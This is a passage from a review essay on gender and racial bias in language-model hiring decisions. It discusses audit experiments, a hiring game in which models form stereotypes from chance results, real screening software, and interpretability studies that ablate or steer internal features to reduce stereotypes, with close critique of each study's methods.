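| *Automating inequality?* | Score a résumé that a model wrote | No average preference, but opposite gaps by occupation |
| Karvonen and Marks | Decide whether to interview, with realistic details | Preference for women |

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave every model the same adverts and the same question, but how often a model chose the woman ranged from 1.4% to 87.3%. An experiment on one model therefore can't establish how language models in general treat women.

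Prompts can have nearly as much influence. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama-3.1 to adopt a disagreeable personality, the share of its interviews that went to women fell from 41% to 11%. The share rose above 95% when they gave it a personality very open to new experiences, or asked it to answer as the women's rights advocate Mary Wollstonecraft. A general preference for men or women that changes so easily is probably not a fixed property of a model, though the associations between particular jobs and genders may be more stable.

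The test format then determines how visible a preference is. A forced choice turns slight preferences into decisions, as Rozado's two tests show, and a selective cutoff can have a similar effect. Format explains differences in the size of preferences better than differences in their direction, because a forced choice can make a preference for women look stronger but can't by itself turn it into a preference for men.

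The choice of occupations can change which gender a model appears to favour. A study of teachers and nurses will tend to find a preference for women, and a study of truck drivers a preference for men, even if the model has no general preference. Researchers should therefore report the gap for each occupation, or at least for groups of occupations with similar shares of women.

Some reports of no bias may also come from tests that couldn't have detected it. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, points out that most studies test only one condition and rarely check whether their method can detect bias. Researchers could check this by adding a bias of known size, such as by telling the model to take a few points off every woman's score, and seeing whether the experiment finds it.

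The disagreement about race is harder to resolve. An and colleagues found a disadvantage for Black men, whereas Gaebler and colleagues and Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured non-White or Black candidates. Pooling women and men can hide a disadvantage for Black men, but it can't explain why models preferred Black candidates across all the realistic prompts. Nobody has published a race experiment on current models that covers as many occupations as *Automating inequality?* does for gender, so it is unclear whether racial gaps follow the racial make-up of occupations in the same way.

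### Stereotypes learned from chance

In all these experiments, a model could have learned its associations from text about real people. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hiring game that researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago used to test whether models would form stereotypes without such text. A model assigns jobs to candidates from four invented ethnic groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki) and then learns whether each hire succeeded. All the candidates are equally likely to succeed in any job.

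The training text contains no labour statistics about the Tufa, so the model can't have learned which jobs they do. The groups also don't differ in the game, so group membership carries no information about success. If a model consistently assigns the Aima to be doctors and the Tufa to other jobs, it must have inferred this pattern from a few lucky or unlucky results.

The 15 models tested sorted the groups into different jobs much more strongly than people had in an earlier version of the game. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did so most strongly. Within a model family, newer and larger models with better reasoning were more biased.

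The researchers explain this by the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. An employer who exploits picks whatever has worked best so far, while one who explores tries other options to learn more. Suppose that an employer estimates each group's chance of success as doctors by

estimate = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

so every group starts at 1/2. A Tufa doctor fails, and the estimate for the Tufa drops to 1/3. An Aima doctor succeeds, and the estimate for the Aima rises to 2/3. The employer now hires another Aima. Even if that one fails, the estimate for the Aima only falls back to 1/2, so the Tufa are still in last place. An employer who always picks the highest estimate may never hire another Tufa doctor, and would then never discover that the first failure was bad luck.

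Each step looks sensible, which may be why better reasoning doesn't help. Because all the groups are equally able, hiring only Aima doctors produces as many successes as hiring at random, so the employer loses nothing and can't see the mistake in the results. Only the Tufa are worse off. The employer would have had just as many successes if it had tried more Tufa doctors.

The game shows that a model can create a stereotype, but it doesn't explain the results for real occupations. A tool that judges each CV in a new conversation gets no feedback about earlier hires, so it can't learn a stereotype this way. The risk is greater for an AI agent that manages hiring over a long period and keeps notes on which employees did well. Real applications also contain evidence about the individual, which might reduce the influence of the applicant's group.

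### Hiring software in use

Experiments with invented candidates can't show what happens to real applicants, and companies rarely let outsiders examine their screening tools. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi mention an early case in which Amazon abandoned an experimental screening tool in 2018 after internal audits found gender bias.

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained data on 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers. One company's software assessed every application. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, describes the software only as "machine learning models" that label each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". It doesn't identify them as language models, so the results aren't evidence about ChatGPT or similar systems.

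Bommasani and colleagues applied the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators use to identify possible discrimination. The rule flags a position if the tool recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group it recommends most. If the tool recommends half of the White applicants, for example, it should recommend at least 40% of the Black applicants. About 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people went to positions that failed this test for their group. Equal recommendation rates would have advanced another 40,000 of their applications.

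Pooling all the positions hid the problem. A tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but seldom for finance jobs can look fair overall, just as opposite gender gaps cancelled out in the résumé scores. Finding the same statistical problem with real applicants, a different kind of software and race instead of gender greatly strengthens the case for checking each occupation separately.

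However, the study didn't use matched candidates, so the applicants for a position may have differed in ways that affected their scores. A failed four-fifths test therefore shows unequal results, but not that race caused them. Stanford HAI's statement that the system "discriminated" against these groups goes further than the test justifies. US law may still require an employer to explain such a difference, whatever its cause.

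Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* examined two AI recruitment platforms in 2026 and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. It also scored generic CVs written by AI higher than ones written by people, even when the AI versions lacked obvious information. When identical CVs can get different scores, a rejected applicant can't show bias by resubmitting their CV once under another name, because the score might have changed anyway. An auditor would have to submit each version many times and compare the average scores, which few applicants can do.

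## Removing occupational stereotypes while keeping name recognition

Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring bias by removing the differences between groups from a model's activations. An employer can accept that, because a model that screens CVs doesn't need an applicant's gender or race. A general assistant sometimes needs this information, for example when it translates a sentence about someone called Lakisha into a language that marks gender. Ideally, a developer would remove the link between the word "nurse" and women but keep the link between the name "Lakisha" and women.

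This works only if the model can lose its association between occupations and demographic groups while keeping the one between names and those groups. Shan and Mueller tested this by switching off parts of Gemma-2-9B and repeating their labelling tests for names and occupations. They reduced the model's racial stereotypes about occupations by about a third, with little effect on its recognition of names. The reduction for gender was much smaller. The results don't show that the model uses separate mechanisms for names and occupations.

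### Activations, features and ablation

Each layer of a model produces a list of activations for every token it reads, usually a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. A concept such as "this word refers to a woman" usually affects many of these numbers, each of which also responds to many unrelated things.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that researchers train to describe the activations in a more readable way. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the description as a sum:

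activations = *f*₁ × *v*₁ + *f*₂ × *v*₂ + … + a fixed offset + an error

Each *v* is a direction in the space of possible activations, and each *f* is the strength of that *feature* in the current token. Training pushes the autoencoder to keep the error small and nearly every *f* at zero, so it describes each token with only a few features. It has many to choose from (64 for every activation in Marks and colleagues' version), so each one can be quite specific. Researchers find out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. The features never describe the activations completely, and in these autoencoders the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation.

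*Ablation* means switching something off to see what changes. To ablate a feature, researchers set its *f* to zero, turn the description back into activations, and run the rest of the model on them. If the model's answer changes, the feature was influencing it.

### Two earlier experiments

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 that carry gender. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The team then kept "nurse" in the sentence but set some of the model's neurons to the values they would have had for "man". Changing a tiny fraction of the neurons, mostly in the earliest layers, had as much effect as changing all of them. The effect of swapping the words was about a thousand times smaller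 in an untrained version of the model, so it came from training.

A second test used WinoBias sentences to examine the model's attention heads, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. Changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing them all.

Gender therefore seemed to be concentrated in a fairly small part of GPT-2. But "man" is male by definition, so the neurons in the first test could encode the meaning of "man" as well as a stereotype about nurses, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

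Marks and colleagues removed a stereotype from a classifier that used a very small language model's activations to tell professors from nurses. They first trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could get every answer right from gender alone. The classifier mostly learned gender. On a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

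The team then read through the 67 features that most influenced the classifier and switched off 55 that they judged irrelevant to profession. Some of the 55 promoted words common in biographies of women. The classifier's accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and its predictions matched gender less often, falling to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The method has since become a standard exercise, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version to compare autoencoders.

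Success here meant that the classifier stopped using gender altogether. Marks and colleagues didn't need to preserve any knowledge of gender, so they didn't check whether the language model could still recognise a woman's name.

### Choosing which features to switch off

Shan and Mueller added that check. They used a published set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, called Gemma Scope, and worked in four steps:

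1. They ran the labelling prompts and recorded which features were active at the end of each name or occupation, just before the model wrote the label.
2. They scored every feature in two ways. The *attribution* score estimates its indirect effect, meaning how much the probability of the label would change without it. The *correlation* score measures how closely the feature's strength follows a particular label, such as "Asian".
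3. They took the 100 features with the highest scores in each layer.
4. They switched those features off and ran the tests for names and occupations again.

The attribution score approximates the effect of ablating a feature, because ablating every feature separately would take too long. It is the average sensitivity of the label's probability to the feature, measured as the feature is raised in small steps from zero to its actual strength. In most layers, the top 100 features accounted for 75% to 85% of the total attribution.

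The correlation and attribution scores can disagree, since a feature might be active for nearly every Asian name but have no influence on the label, or influence the label without being specific to any group. Shan and Mueller therefore also tried the features on both lists, and those on the attribution list but not the correlation list. They made separate lists from the name tests and the occupation tests.

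### Results for race and gender

The table shows the results with the label written last. For names, it gives the percentage that the model labelled correctly. For occupations, it gives the average KL divergence from an even split, so a lower number means the labels are less one-sided.

| Features switched off | Race: names | Race: occupations | Gender: names | Gender: occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
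| None | 94.9% | 0.910 bits | 87.3% | 0.686 bits |
| From name tests, by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| From name tests, by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| From name tests, on both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 | 87.5% | 0.688 |
| From name tests, attribution list only | 93.1% | 0.615 | 88.1% | 0.638 |
| From occupation tests, by attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 | 87.3% | 0.662 |
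| From occupation tests, by correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 | 87.6% | 0.690 |
| From occupation tests, on both lists | 94.6% | 0.911 | 87.5% | 0.693 |
| From occupation tests, attribution list only | 94.5% | 0.653 | 87.3% | 0.663 |

In the best result for race, the ablation lowered the score from 0.910 to 0.599 bits, or 34%, and reduced accuracy on names by two percentage points. Random labels would average about 0.32 bits, so the ablation removed roughly half of the one-sidedness not due to chance. The score fell by more than a bit for sheriffs, engineers and cashiers, but rose for janitors, carpenters and counselors.

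Choosing features by correlation made the racial labels more one-sided, and switching off the features on both lists nearly doubled the score. Part of that increase may be an artefact, because some ablations left the model with fewer valid labels, and an occupation with only one automatically gets the maximum score of 2 bits.

The gender result is much weaker than the drop in the average score from 0.686 to 0.644 bits suggests, because three of the 41 occupations account for almost all of the fall. Cook fell by 0.59 bits, and CEO and supervisor by 0.54 each, a total of 1.67 bits out of a net fall of about 1.72. Shan and Mueller report that nearly all the occupations had exactly the same score before and after.

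Changing one of eight unanimous labels produces a fall of 0.54 bits, and a fall of 0.59 bits is consistent with one change among seven valid labels. The main gender result therefore seems to depend on about three changed labels out of 328. The gain in accuracy on names is similarly small, about 11 labels out of 1,600.

This doesn't prove that the ablation left gender stereotypes intact, because under greedy decoding the probabilities could shift a good deal without changing any labels.

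### Education

For education, Shan and Mueller compared the labels with Bureau of Labor Statistics data instead of an even split, and attribution was the worse of the two scoring methods. Switching off the features with the highest attribution raised the divergence from that data by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969 bits. The model then answered "Bachelor" for many jobs. Before the ablation it gave counselors a master's degree 75% of the time, and afterward it never did.

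Choosing features by correlation instead reduced the divergence by 30.7%, to 1.172 bits, but even this didn't improve the results for every job. Before the ablation, the model labelled every lawyer "Doctoral", which is reasonable because the Bureau groups law degrees with doctorates. Afterwards, it did so only 43% of the time.

The education features also affected the other tests. Ablating those with the highest attribution lowered the gender score for occupations to 0.619 bits, further than ablating the features the team had chosen for their influence on gender. This counts against the idea that the ablations removed a mechanism specific to gender stereotypes. It seems more likely that many different disturbances make the labels slightly less uniform.

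### Fewer mistakes about pronouns

The most convincing gender result comes from the Winogender sentences. Shan and Mueller switched off the gender features they had found using occupations, then tested the model on the 240 sentences in which the pronoun conflicts with the job's usual gender. With features chosen by attribution, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6%, or 24 more correct answers. Their figures imply that accuracy on the sentences that fit the stereotype fell slightly, from about 87% to 85%, so the gap between the two kinds of sentence shrank from 17 percentage points to less than 6.

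This is what should happen if the model relies less on stereotypes. The same ablation left its accuracy on the gender of names at 87.3%. The change is also more useful than making the labels more even, because it corrects misreadings.

However, the other three ways of choosing features did almost as well, with accuracies of 78.3% to 78.9% on the conflicting sentences. The lowest is only three sentences behind the best. The features on both lists raised accuracy by 8.7 points even though they had made the gender labels for occupations slightly more one-sided, so whatever improved the reading of pronouns can't be what determines those labels.

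Four different selections of features all work, which raises the question of whether any selection would. Shan and Mueller report no test in which they switched off random features, so the question remains open for both Winogender and the labelling tests. A second useful control would be to pass the activations through the autoencoder without switching anything off, because its imperfect description of them can change the model's behaviour by itself.

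### Whether the mechanisms are independent

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and legitimate recognition are "mechanistically independent", yet describe racial bias as "deeply entangled" with the recognition of race. In their view, the model's gender bias relies on general markers that affect all occupations alike, which makes it easier to separate from name recognition. Its racial bias relies on stereotypes about particular jobs, so the same ablation can reduce bias for engineers and increase it for janitors.

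Independence could mean simply that a developer can reduce one association without losing the other. The race result supports this, at least for one model and one prompt format. The table is evidence against the stronger claim that the model uses separate parts for names and occupations. Switching off features found in the name tests reduced racial stereotypes about occupations the most and left the labelling of names mostly intact. If the parts were separate, switching them off should have damaged the labelling of names and left occupations alone. Switching off the features found by correlation in the occupation tests lowered accuracy on names by 14 points and slightly increased occupational bias.

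A simpler explanation is that name associations are stronger. A model may have many overlapping ways to recognise that Lakisha is usually a Black woman's name, so it can lose its top 100 features in each layer and still get the answer right. Its link between sheriffs and a race is probably much weaker, so a small disturbance could change the label. Name recognition would then survive even if the model processes names and occupations in the same way.

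The most influential features that Shan and Mueller examined also raise doubts, because they respond to dates, numbers, scientific terms and programming code, which have no obvious connection to gender or race. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal and technical language as a sign of competence, and associates competence with particular groups. But the prompts contained little except a list of words and strict instructions about dashes, line breaks and labels in angle brackets. Features that respond to code and structured text might instead help the model follow those instructions.

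The effects on fluency fit this explanation. Shan and Mueller measured *perplexity*, or how poorly another language model predicts a text, which rises when the output becomes messy. It rose by 30% on average when they chose features by attribution, and by 70.5% for the gender features from the occupation tests. This criticism largely does not apply to the best race result, where perplexity rose by only 3.4%.

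Asking for the label first changed the results again. In this format, every race ablation made the racial labels for occupations more one-sided and reduced accuracy on names. Gemma-2-9B's racial labels were already about as even as random ones here, so the ablations had little room to improve them. The loss of accuracy on names is more serious, because it should not happen if stereotypes and name recognition rely on independent mechanisms. For gender, the ablations reduced the stereotypes but also hurt accuracy on names.

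In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the gender score for occupations fell by about 24% and the race score by only 2.5% to 3.9%, the reverse of the larger model's pattern. This result is inconclusive because the smaller model's gender labels were close to random from the start. Shan and Mueller couldn't repeat the experiment on Llama models because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use.

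### Tests on other models

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, came closest to repeating the test but reached the opposite conclusion. They studied only gender, in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Their *factual* questions about gender involve pronouns, names such as Mary and John, and words such as "sister", while their *stereotypical* ones involve jobs and traits, as in "the nurturing person". They found the neurons that most influenced the answers to stereotypical questions and switched off the top 10 or 50.

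Turning off 50 neurons in Llama reduced its stereotyped answers from 78.8% to 52.5% of the stereotypical questions, but it also reduced its accuracy on the factual questions from 100% to about 90%. Veloso and Schütze conclude that stereotypes and factual knowledge are severely entangled. They warn that researchers who tested only for stereotypes would have judged the ablation a success and missed the drop in factual accuracy.

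Unlike Shan and Mueller, they also switched off random neurons as a control. This had no significant effect, so the damage came from the particular neurons they had selected. Switching off neurons that mattered for stereotypical questions but not for the other kinds had less impact and didn't change the model's final answers, which suggests that the influential neurons are mostly shared across the kinds of questions.

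The two sets of results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. In Llama, stereotyped answers fell by 26 percentage points and correct factual answers by about 10, so the ablation affected stereotypes more. Most of the lost stereotyped answers became neutral ones, such as "they" or "person", which is arguably the right response when nobody has stated a gender.

Some of the damage may also come from working with neurons, which are less specific than the features of an autoencoder. Marks and colleagues had compared the two in their classifier, using the balanced biographies to pick the 55 neurons or features that contributed most to its use of gender. The classifier's answers matched gender 54.3% of the time after they removed the features and 73.2% of the time after they removed the neurons. Its accuracy on profession was also lower with the neurons removed than with the features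 removed.

Veloso and Schütze also examined *circuits*, the smallest sets of connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. In Llama, the circuit for guessing gender from a stereotype worked just as well for guessing it from a pronoun, which is strong evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism. The circuits for names were the least useful for other tasks. Knowledge of names, which Shan and Mueller tested, may therefore be a partial exception to the entanglement.

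Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, switched off features one at a time in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Their results show how unpredictable ablation can be. With the same Gemma Scope autoencoders that Shan and Mueller used, 58% of the ablations reduced bias. No feature tested in any model had a consistent effect across social categories such as age, disability and gender. The study didn't test race or name recognition.

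They also compared two sets of autoencoders for the same Llama model. One set clearly reduced bias on average, and the other barely reduced it. The sets differ in several ways, including the languages in their training text, so the cause is uncertain. But how easy a stereotype seems to remove may depend partly on which autoencoders are used.

Their work may also explain why attribution and correlation identify such different features. Information about stereotypes was easiest to read from the middle layers, but the activations that most influenced the answer were in the final layer. A feature can therefore carry a lot of information about a group and still have little effect on what the model writes.

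Other attempts to trace bias to a few parts of a model have had little success. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, found that switching off influential neurons barely changed how likely a model was to produce stereotypes. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied mortgage decisions by Gemma-3-12B and couldn't trace its representation of race to particular features of an autoencoder. The model treated applicants with Black and White names alike, but amplifying the internal difference between the names could reverse its decisions. If a model's representation of race is spread across many features, switching off a chosen hundred in each layer may leave much of that representation in place.

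## Gender, race and names in a model's estimate of competence

The internal difference between Black and White names in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model could be harmless, since a model can represent the race a name suggests without rating the applicant lower. Fuentes and Mueller tested whether gender, race and income change a model's internal estimate of how competent a person is, which would be more worrying. They report such changes in three small models whose answers were mostly even-handed. Their evidence is stronger for cases where users ask a model questions than for hiring.

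### The expertise direction

Fuentes and Mueller wrote two sets of sentences that mention no particular profession. The expert set includes "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and the novice set includes "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They recorded a model's activations at one of its middle layers, averaged them over each set, and subtracted:

*e* = average activations for expert sentences − average activations for novice sentences

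Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in the first person, should largely cancel out. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, much like the line from "he" to "she" in a word embedding. To score a new prompt, they measured how far the activations at its last token lie along that direction:

expertise score = (activations · *e*) ÷ length of *e*

The dot means multiplying each activation by the matching number in *e* and adding up the results.

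For each of 20 common US professions, GPT-5 wrote 100 questions that people might ask at work. A quarter were for apprentices and the rest for people with 2, 10 or 20 years of experience. After each question, the user added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman", with or without naming a profession. Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B answered each question five times, giving 10,000 answers per model for each group.

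The score passed some basic checks. In nearly every profession, it was higher when the user's job matched the question than when the job came from an unrelated field. It was also higher for adults than for children, and higher for college graduates than for people who had never attended college, except in Gemma-2-2B.

Fuentes and Mueller compared this internal score with the reading level of the answers, because people tend to use simpler language with someone they think is a beginner. Their measure of reading level averages two standard formulas based on sentence length and word difficulty. Texts written for elementary, intermediate and advanced learners of English scored 8.8, 10.0 and 10.7 on average.

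### Steering

A score that rises with expertise might still play no part in the model's answers. *Steering* tests this by adding the direction to the activations while the model is working:

new activations = old activations + α × *e*

The answers became harder to read when a positive α pushed the model towards its representation of an expert, and easier to read when a negative α pushed it towards a novice.

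The same direction affected the results of a hiring task. Fuentes and Mueller took 111 IT résumés from Karvonen and Marks, gave each names that suggested a Black or White woman or man, and asked the models to answer "Yes" or "No" on whether to hire the candidate. The table shows how often each model accepted candidates.

| Model | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
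| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The result for Gemma-2-2B is the most convincing, because steering it up and down had equal and opposite effects, which would be unlikely if the intervention only disrupted the model. Steering Gemma-2-9B up had no effect, so the drop when steering it down could be partly due to disruption. Fuentes and Mueller report no test with a random direction of the same size, which would have helped to rule this out.

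The interventions were also very large. With an α of 5, steering adds five times the difference between the average expert sentence and the average novice one. If the effect on Gemma-2-2B is proportional to α, the 25-percentage-point change in its hiring rate works out to about 5 points for a shift equal to the expert–novice difference. A gap between women and men a tenth that size would then change the hiring rate by only about half a point. Steering shows that the direction can influence decisions, but not that the differences between groups are big enough to do so.

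It's also unclear whether the direction represents expertise in particular. Fuentes and Mueller built similar directions for other qualities, and most of them pointed roughly the same way. When they steered Llama-3-8B along the collaboration direction, its hiring rate ranged from 85.4% to 100%. The "expertise" direction may therefore partly represent a generally good impression of the candidate. The candidates Llama-3-8B rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so the model doesn't normally seem to choose by this score, although pushing the score far enough changes its choices.

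### Which groups scored higher

When users gave only their race, Gemma-2-2B scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian ones. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. It scored White men considerably lower than Black and Hispanic women when the prompt combined race and gender.

These gaps don't look like the usual American stereotypes that Asian people are technically skilled and rich people are competent. The order of the groups generally stayed the same after post-training, but Gemma-2-9B's low scores for White users were an exception, so post-training may explain some of that model's results. A phrase like "low income" might also change the score for reasons unrelated to competence. By Fuentes and Mueller's definition, the gaps count as bias whichever group they favour, but they are weak evidence that the models have learned society's prejudices about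 who is competent.

Stating a relevant profession usually narrowed the gaps in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B. Narrower gaps make sense, because a user's profession is much better evidence of expertise than their race.

The reading level of the answers varied much less. It hardly changed with gender, and an appendix reports only a small, consistent difference by race, in favour of Asian users. Income was the main exception, with users who said they had a high income getting more complex answers in most professions. If this was also true of Gemma-2-9B, it gave low-income users simpler answers even though its internal expertise score for them was higher, so that score can't have caused the difference.

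Fuentes and Mueller are inconsistent about how reliable the internal gaps are. In the text, they present the racial differences as evidence of hidden bias, but in the caption of the chart showing them, they report no significant differences for gender or race. The caption may refer only to reading levels, which are also in the chart. In the appendix, they do report significant gaps within individual professions, but the direction of these gaps varies by profession and model. With 20 professions, three models and several pairs of groups, a few such gaps would probably arise by chance.

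Reading level is also a narrow test of how a model treats people. A model could give a woman and a man equally complex answers but recommend different salaries. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) examined the content of advice and found that signs of identity in a user's writing affected it. The models recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants than for White ones and applied different standards of care to patients of different ethnicities with the same symptoms. Some of what Fuentes and Mueller call hidden bias might therefore be visible in the answers if researchers measured something other than reading level.

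### No detectable gap in hiring

In the hiring task, the models treated all four groups about equally. Gemma-2-2B accepted between 52 and 56 of the 111 résumés, depending on the group the name suggested. Gemma-2-9B accepted between 85 and 89, and Llama-3-8B accepted 105 or 106.

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. The margin of error for Gemma-2-2B is about ±9 percentage points. Every résumé appeared under all four kinds of name, so counting the résumés whose result changed with the name would have been a more sensitive test.

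In the hiring experiment, Fuentes and Mueller found no significant difference between groups in any model's internal expertise scores. Gemma-2-2B's averages ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07 across the four groups. These results, reported in the appendix, contradict the main text, which describes hiring as another case in which the internal signals differ between groups while the decisions don't. The experiment therefore shows that steering works on a second task, but not that the models have a hidden bias in hiring. The evidence for hidden bias comes from the professional questions, where users stated their group outright. Names are a weaker cue, which may be why the hiring experiment found no significant internal gaps.

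Fuentes and Mueller's prompts may also have been too simple to reveal a gap. Their example prompts contain only a job title, a résumé and an instruction to answer yes or no, and the models that Karvonen and Marks tested showed little bias until the hiring task became more realistic.

### How an occupation changes the gender of a name

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) studied gender rather than competence in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They are a different team from the one that had models score 361,000 résumés.

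To find a gender direction, the researchers took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and recorded each word's activations in 6,000 sentences taken or adapted from Wikipedia. They then calculated the direction that best accounted for the differences within the pairs. None of the pairs contained a name, so the researchers could use names as an independent test.

They placed 470 first names in a fixed set of sentences and measured how far each name lay along this direction. A name's position correlated strongly with the percentage of women among people with that name in Social Security records. A simple classifier given only the position predicted a name's usual gender correctly 68% to 81% of the time, about as often as one given all of the activations. A random direction gives roughly 50%. The errors are partly due to the many names on the list that both women and men use.

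The team then wrote sentences of the form "[Name] is a nurse" for 28 occupations. Occupations done mostly by women moved the name towards the female end of the direction and made the model more likely to answer "female" when asked for the person's gender. Occupations done mostly by men had the opposite effect. Strongly gendered names moved less than ambiguous ones in every model except OLMo-7B.

This is broadly how someone who combined the evidence correctly would behave. The table applies the earlier odds calculation for nurses to three imaginary names, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' shares for 2025. Each figure is the chance that the person is a woman.

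| Name | Any worker | Registered nurse | Carpenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% women | 98.9% | 99.9% | 76% |
| Equally common among women and men | 47.1% | 87.3% | 3.1% |
| 99% men | 0.9% | 6.5% | 0.03% |

Occupation is almost enough to determine a person's gender when their name is ambiguous, but it usually matters much less when the name is clear. Female carpenters are the exception, because being a carpenter is such strong evidence of being a man that considerable doubt remains even when 99% of people with the name are women.

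The gender the model assigns to a name already reflects the occupation next to it, so it is hard to treat names as signal and occupations as noise, as Shan and Mueller did. Removing the influence of occupations would make little difference to the model's estimate of gender for a nurse named Mary, but it would remove the best available clue to the gender of a nurse with an ambiguous name. Shan and Mueller's test couldn't detect this loss because it listed names without occupations.

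Results in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) suggest that a name and a job affect the same internal representation of a user's gender. The researchers trained probes on conversations in which users stated their gender, then applied them to users who mentioned only a name or a job. In Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, the probe gave a typical woman's name a more female score than a typical man's name 98.9% of the time. Scores for occupations also followed the gender makeup of the workforce, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.87 in three models.

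### From a name to a guess about someone's job

Names also influence which occupation a model predicts for a person. An and colleagues gave the models short biographies and asked for the person's occupation. They used 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations, half about women and half about men. They inserted each of the 470 names into every biography, for a total of about 3.6 million prompts per model.

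Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians more often when they had women's names and pastors more often when they had men's names. The correlation between accuracy and the percentage of people with the name who are women was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors. In one example, the model classified a nutrition blogger's biography as a dietitian's under the name Bonnie and a personal trainer's under the name Hunter. However, the biography also mentions the blogger's pregnancy, which made it an odd text under a man's name.

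A name is weak evidence about someone's job, but a model that used it to choose between two plausible occupations would often be right in the real world. In this experiment the names carried no information about the job, because the team had assigned them without regard to it. So a model can associate a name with a gender, which Shan and Mueller would count as legitimate, and then produce a stereotype by inferring an occupation from that gender.

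An and colleagues also checked whether the internal gender direction could identify the occupations with biased guesses. For each occupation, they calculated how closely the name's position on the direction followed the probability of the correct answer. Across the 28 occupations, this measure had a moderate to strong rank correlation with the bias in the guesses: 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.76 in Mistral-7B, 0.86 in OLMo-7B and 0.90 in Phi-3.5-mini. However, it missed bias for nurses and journalists, and wrongly indicated bias for physicians and accountants.

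Even the strong correlations were to some extent inevitable, because the internal measure includes the probability that the model gives to the correct occupation, which largely determines whether its guess is right. An auditor who had only the activations would probably do worse.

### Internal differences that don't change behaviour

Fuentes and Mueller call a model biased if irrelevant attributes change its internal estimate of competence, even if its output stays the same. One argument for this view is that a demeaning representation is itself a harm. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, attribute this argument to the researcher Kate Crawford, who holds that representing Black people as inherently more criminal is a harm whether or not any hiring decision depends on it. The argument is persuasive for a search result or a story, which people see, but less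 so for activations that nobody sees and that never affect an answer.

Other researchers want evidence from models' behaviour. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite family. When asked to divide 100 probability points between levels of social status, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones. But when it scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, fellowships and university places, and clients for legal aid, the average difference in scores between the two groups of surnames was 0.01 points. Across the eight models, the strength of the association between surname and status correlated only weakly (0.20) with the surname's effect on decisions.

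The small effects on decisions are good evidence that a model can contain a stereotype without applying it. The correlation is much weaker evidence, because with eight models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and none of the models showed much favouritism for the associations to predict. The main decision prompts also told the models how to weigh each qualification, which limited how much a surname could matter, although removing those weights didn't produce a reliable preference for elite names either. Abdullah X inferred the associations from the models' answers, so the study doesn't directly test whether activations predict decisions.

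Earlier research is mixed on whether internal measures of bias agree with output measures. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) notes that the two don't always correlate, so some researchers doubt that internal measures are worthwhile. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites studies on both sides. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) reports that its internal measure correlated positively with every output measure it tried on two Gemma models. Some of those output measures correlated negatively with each other, so disagreement with one of them doesn't prove that an internal measure is wrong.

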